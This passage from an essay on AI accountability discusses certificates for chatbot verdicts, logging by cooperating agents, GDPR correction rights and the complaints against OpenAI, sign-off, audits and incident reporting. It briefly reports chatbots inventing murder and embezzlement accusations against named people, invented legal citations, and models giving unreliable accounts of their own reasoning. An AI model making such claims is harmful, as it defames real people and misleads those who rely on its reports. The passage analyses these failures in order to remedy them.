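- *Licensed denial*: a valid certificate supports the denial, and none supports the claim.
- *Undetermined*: valid certificates support neither side, or both.

These statuses concern what the system is entitled to output, not what is true. "Undetermined" also differs from a refusal based on low confidence. A developer can make a chatbot decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below 90%, then lower that threshold when customers complain. Under Jülich's rule, a model that is 99% confident but has no certificate must still answer "Undetermined" and give a reason. He lists five possible reasons, illustrated here with questions a pharmacy might get.

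| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No approved source gives a dose for this medicine |
| Inadequate certificate | The only leaflet on file is for a different product |
| Calculation does not settle it | The safe limit for this patient lies somewhere between six and nine tablets, and she asked about eight |
| Out of time or computing power | The system reached its limit before it finished checking |
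| Conflict | Two approved sources give different limits |

A good record is not enough. A customer who knows that a chatbot gets 99 doses in 100 right knows something about the chatbot, but she has not seen any grounds for the dose on her screen. Jülich admits that he asks more of machines than of people. A journalist can usually be identified and made to publish a correction, but there may be nobody in that position when a machine gives a verdict, so the grounds for the verdict have to be available from the start. This argument is weaker for the pharmacy's chatbot, because the tribunal in Moffatt's case held a company responsible for everything on its website, and stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, whose output may not be anybody's claim.

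### A correct calculation from a bad record

A system can produce a valid proof about its own computation and still lack grounds for its public claims. Suppose a program scores medical records for the risk of liver disease. An auditor might be able to verify that a patient's score stays between 0.71 and 0.78 even if the lab results contain small rounding errors. That proof would still be valid if the lab had mixed up two patients' blood samples.

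Jülich therefore requires public grounds as well, such as authenticated records, sworn testimony or the findings of an official body. Somebody who doubts the calculation can ask an auditor to rerun it, but checking the blood sample requires going to the laboratory. The grounds must also concern the case in question, so a genuine report on one oil lease proves nothing about another lease that the same official awarded.

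When a claim depends on a number reaching a threshold τ, the system calculates a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* and follows a simple rule:

- if ℓ ≥ τ, the number reaches the threshold;
- if *u* < τ, it does not;
- otherwise, the calculation settles nothing.

Many systems instead compare a single best estimate with the threshold. This comparison always gives an answer, even when the true value could easily be on the other side.

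### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich's main example is fictional and loosely based on the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s. A cabinet secretary called Brat Fable leases federal oil reserves to companies on generous terms, and people hear rumours that company executives gave him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot named Tooth Social whether he is corrupt.

The chatbot's published standard divides "serious corruption" into elements, each of which needs support. At first, there are only a few records. Later, a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony.

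| Element | First query | After the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable held the office | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| He received a benefit | Records incomplete | Subpoenaed records show it |
| The lease terms were below market value | No valuation | Valuation shows it |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000, so unsettled | Between $760,000 and $840,000, so established |
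| The benefit was in exchange for the terms | No official finding | The committee found that it was |
| **Status** | Undetermined | Licensed assertion |

An ordinary chatbot might answer the first query with "It is likely that he behaved corruptly", which many readers would take as a verdict. Tooth Social instead lists which elements the record supports and which it doesn't.

After the second answer, a citizen accepts that the payments bought the lease terms but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. A different threshold could change the result. On the committee's evidence, the benefit was between $760,000 and $840,000, so a threshold of $800,000 would leave it unsettled whether the benefit was large enough. If the threshold were $900,000, the benefit would be too small.

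Jülich holds that the institutions that set the threshold must defend it through the usual legal and political procedures. The chatbot only applies the threshold, and the certificate records how. The certificate does not make anyone responsible for the verdict. Sparrow and Flenady want a competent person to vouch for a machine's output, and Jülich agrees that somebody must accept responsibility before an output can justify anything. But vouching for a claim does not provide grounds for it, so in his view the public needs both the grounds and someone who accepts responsibility.

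The accusation is much harder to deny than to assert, because one corrupt exchange is enough to establish it, but a denial has to rule out every lease and gift the standard covers. Even if a court found that one payment had nothing to do with the leases, there could be others. An innocent official might therefore remain "Undetermined" for years, which many people would read as a sign of guilt. Jülich suggests adding allegations that each name a particular act and payment, which a single document could refute. This would help Fable, but an "Undetermined" label could still hurt someone like Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The label would be better than a false accusation, but it would still suggest that the accusation might have some basis.

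### What it costs to answer every question

Suppose a company promises a certified yes or no to every question within its system's scope. According to Jülich's *design lemma*, the company would then have a method for settling all those questions with proof. The argument is short:

1. Take any question in the scope. The system has to answer within its limits on time and computing power, so it returns an assertion or a denial.
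2. The answer has to be certified, so the system's record contains valid grounds for it. For a denial, those grounds must actually refute the claim.
3. The record is finite and every certificate in it can be checked, so a search will find those grounds.
4. The same steps work for every question in the scope, so together they are a method for settling all of them.

Where no such method exists, the company cannot keep its promise. It can give some verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of proof as a denial (so that Fable is "not corrupt" until somebody proves otherwise), or declare the hard questions out of scope. Jülich prefers to keep those questions in scope and answer "Undetermined" when there are not enough grounds for a verdict.

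The lemma's conclusion follows almost directly from the promise, but the lemma helps to show where a chatbot can always answer. A pharmacy could store the approved adult dose of every product it sells, and looking up the product would settle every question about those doses. No table can settle whether paracetamol is safe for a particular customer who has hepatitis and drinks alcohol. As Jülich points out, the lemma also doesn't strictly apply to the corruption example. It assumes that a certificate proves or refutes the claim, which a committee's report does not do.

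### Would the certificate work in practice?

The rule works only if the system can identify the claim it is about to make. That is easy when a chatbot fills in a template such as "The maximum dose of ___ is ___", but hard when it writes freely. A sentence such as "Many people wonder how the secretary could afford his ranch" contains no outright accusation, so it could pass the check. Jülich does not solve this problem. He recommends templates for now and admits that his rule does not cover persuasion by emphasis or tone.

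It is also unclear who should write the standards. Jülich leaves this to legal, democratic or professional processes, and he admits that a certificate is only as good as the institutions behind it. If Fable's allies controlled the committee, they could have it clear him in its report or release only the documents that suited them. The system would treat the report as valid evidence either way. A citizen could see that the verdict depended on the committee, but she could object only if she already knew enough to distrust it.

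Nobody can say in general how often such a system would answer "Undetermined", because the rate depends on its scope and standards. A company could lower the rate by finding records that settle old questions, but also by excluding every question that needs a congressional finding, so a falling rate is not necessarily an improvement. Jülich therefore wants companies to log excluded questions separately and outsiders to audit any changes to the rules. For a general-purpose chatbot, the rate would probably be very high, since few political accusations ever get an official finding, and users might then switch to a chatbot that answers everything.

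Abstaining can harm people too. If a benefits office must decide a claim by a legal deadline and its system returns "Undetermined", someone still has to decide whether to pay. People with incomplete or inaccurate records would get this answer more often, so Jülich proposes tracking how often each group gets it and guaranteeing these people a quick human review.

Most people would probably never read a certificate. In the experiment by Knor and colleagues, citing sources did not make people more likely to check an answer. Jülich cites this as a reason to require grounds before a machine gives a verdict. But people who ignore cited sources will ignore certificates too, and the word "certified" might make them trust a verdict that rests on a bad standard. The best reply is that a few motivated readers may be enough. For example, Avianca's lawyers discovered that the cases cited against their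 client could not be found.

The proposal is most convincing for narrow subjects with accepted sources, such as approved doses, filing deadlines or entries in a public register. For these, a simple lookup could provide most of the certificate. On contested political questions, the proposal would mainly help people see which standard they are arguing about.

### When several agents produce one answer

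A certificate covers one answer from one system, but companies increasingly connect several AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The pharmacy's chatbot might request the dose from a supplier's agent, and another agent might translate the reply for the customer. If she reads "twelve", somebody has to find out where the number came from.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to take part in such an inquiry, both by giving explanations and by demanding them. The two computer scientists draw on research about how governments, hospitals and companies hold people to account. In most of that research, someone may demand an account if they delegated a task or have another legitimate interest in it. They can ask only about that task, and they need the power to impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate.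 First one party reports what it did, then the other questions the report, and finally the questioner reaches a judgment.

Their example is an earthquake relief mission with robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the condition of wounded people gets worse. The human operator asks the robot why it took a longer route. It reports that a rescue robot was blocking the direct one, and the rescue robot confirms this. The supply robot then met an obstacle that was not on its map. It didn't request a new aerial survey because its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

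The operator concludes that the rule was at fault and lowers the limit to one hour. She also sends a large drone with the supplies and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later, several of them break down. Her supervisor investigates and finds that she never asked a technician about the maintenance schedule. The operator, who had earlier demanded an account, now has to explain her own decision.

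This inquiry depends on what the agents recorded. Cranefield and Oren think an agent's log should include the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, the reasons for its choice and the result. In the pharmacy case, a log of only the final answer wouldn't show whether the supplier agent sent "twelve" or the chatbot misread "eight". The logs would also need to include the supplier agent's exact reply and the version of the data sheet it used.

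An agent may serve several customers at once, so showing one customer the full log could expose another's medical details. Few people could read the full log anyway. Cranefield and Oren suggest that the agent give a short account first and add detail in response to questions.

That makes the agent's choice of what to report very important. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, and investigators may not even have the original reasoning. When Henselmans and colleagues tested how well models defended their verdicts, GPT-5.4's reasoning came back encrypted, and they could get only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Logs of messages, documents and actions are safer evidence because investigators can compare them with the records of the other agents.

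An inquiry also takes time and money, so not every error justifies one. Cranefield and Oren imagine a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. Nobody can reasonably complain if it takes 25, even though 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late and the passenger misses an expensive flight, a complaint may bring some compensation but would often cost more than it gained. But a wrong dose of paracetamol is worth investigating even if nobody was hurt, because the same mistake might hurt the next customer.

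After the inquiry comes the remedy. Cranefield and Oren take four types from research on public services, all of which could apply to the pharmacy:

- Redress: give the customer the right dose and contact everyone else who received the wrong one.
- Compensation: pay for the harm.
- Sanction: penalise whoever was responsible, for example by ending the supplier's contract.
- Non-repetition: change the system so that it cannot happen again.

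Those in the chain may need to fix the system even if nobody was at fault. But each new rule adds work, as the postponed maintenance showed, and Cranefield and Oren warn that organisations tend to add procedures after every failure.

They also expect an agent to perform better if it may face sanctions, since a rational agent will try to avoid them. This is plausible if designers make avoiding sanctions one of the agent's goals, though Butlin and Viebahn would say that the agent still has nothing to lose in the sense that assertion requires. The logs and questions would be useful either way, because the company can learn from them even if nothing matters to the software. The paper that discusses sanctions is a research agenda with a made-up example, so it provides no evidence yet that agents can do this well. Meanwhile, companies can use a simple tool it describes, a chart that lists everyone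 who works on a task but names only one person who has the final say and answers for the result.

### A right to correct false statements about oneself

People in the European Union already have a legal right to challenge some false outputs. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Article 15 lets people see what a company holds about them and where it came from, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. They can use both rights without proving that they lost money.

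Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested these rights after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI told him it could not correct the date. It could only block answers about him, which would also have hidden the accurate information, according to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), a statement from noyb, the campaign group he founded. The group complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 without naming him, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

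A more serious case followed in Norway, where Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the complaint the group filed for him that March. The group asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. It also argues that OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" is no defence, because a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it may not comply.

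ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, because OpenAI updated it to search the web when somebody asks about a person. The group objects that the false information may still be in the model. This is hard to assess, because an invented story need not be stored anywhere. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is not a copy of an error in the training data. Deleting training documents might therefore change nothing. A regulator could more usefully order OpenAI to test ChatGPT's answers about Holmen now and after each update.

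Jansen also raises the preliminary question of whether an invented statement legally counts as personal data at all, and suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen should have a strong case under that test, because he asked a factual question and the answer mixed the accusation with true details of his life. A user who asked for a crime story with a murderer of the same name would have a weaker case.

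Neither man has received a decision he can use. Both complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin. noyb's record of Schrems's complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025. Its record of Holmen's complaint listed that one as pending on 24 November 2026, twenty months after he complained, with no new entry since June 2025.

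Part of the delay comes from the EU's rule that one national regulator should lead each cross-border case. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, mainly over privacy failures in training and launching ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland had taken over as lead regulator before Italy decided. The court did not say whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator also has more work. Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that the number of people contacting it rose 45% in 2025, largely because complainants use language models to write their complaints.

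Regulators can get companies to make changes without a final ruling. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had warned users too little about errors and, until recently, had not tested whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate. They also found that it had not given everyone an easy and effective way to correct those statements.

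Even a well-enforced right of this kind would cover only some falsehoods. It protects individuals, so the two Munich publishers whose shop Google's overview called dubious could not have used it. It also would not help the pharmacy's customer, because the false statement was about paracetamol rather than the customer.

### Signatures, audits and incident reports

Organisations have older ways of catching errors. They can make a named person approve each output, let an outsider test the whole system, or collect reports of what went wrong. The best evidence on these methods comes mostly from other fields.

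A signature makes one person answerable for a machine-generated claim, but it doesn't ensure that she can spot an error in it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. Many lawyers also sign filings that cite invented cases, although they could have checked whether the cases existed. Sign-off is therefore most useful when the signer has time to check the claim against an independent source, as a pharmacist might check a dose against a table of approved doses.

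An *independent audit* can find patterns that no single signer sees, such as a chatbot getting one dose in fifty wrong. Cranefield and Oren trace auditing to officials in ancient Egypt and Greece who checked accounts against clear standards. Audits still need clear standards, so a chatbot's answers about doses are easier to audit than its answers about corruption.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because factories were assigned to the two groups at random, this is strong evidence that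 the new rules for auditors caused these changes.

Current rules for AI often lack these safeguards. The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, which requires a yearly audit at the company's expense. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that generates conversation. An auditor might therefore never test accusations that the model makes up without searching. Audits can also fail to appear. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audits from only 18. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools are covered.

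*Incident reporting* helps only if somebody notices the incident. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff did not think they had to report them. Chatbot users are even less likely to report errors, because many never find out that an answer was false. Unlike the customer who ended up in hospital, one who took nine tablets and felt fine would not report the wrong dose.

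Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. American aviation addresses this by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and by giving them some protection from penalties if the mistake was not deliberate. AI companies have a similar reason to stay quiet, because a report could help somebody sue them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, but a report does not correct anything by itself. Robby Starbuck repeatedly told Google about false statements, and by his account its AI tools kept producing new ones.

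For the pharmacy, a signed table of doses would prevent the most harm, because a pharmacist can check it before any customer sees it. An audit could then test whether the chatbot follows the table. Incident reports could reveal questions that neither the pharmacist nor the auditor had thought of.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | Whom it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A verdict without grounds that anyone can check | The institutions that set the standard, for the standard; somebody else must vouch for the verdict |
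| Logs and questioning of agents | An error that nobody can trace through several systems | Whoever ran the agent, set its rules or supervised it |
| Right to correction | A lasting falsehood about a named person | The company that controls the data, such as OpenAI |
| Named person's sign-off | A claim that goes out unchecked | The person who signs |
| Independent audit | A pattern of errors that no single user can see | The developer or deployer, and the auditor for the report |
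| Incident reporting | A harmful error that happens again | The company that must report it and respond |
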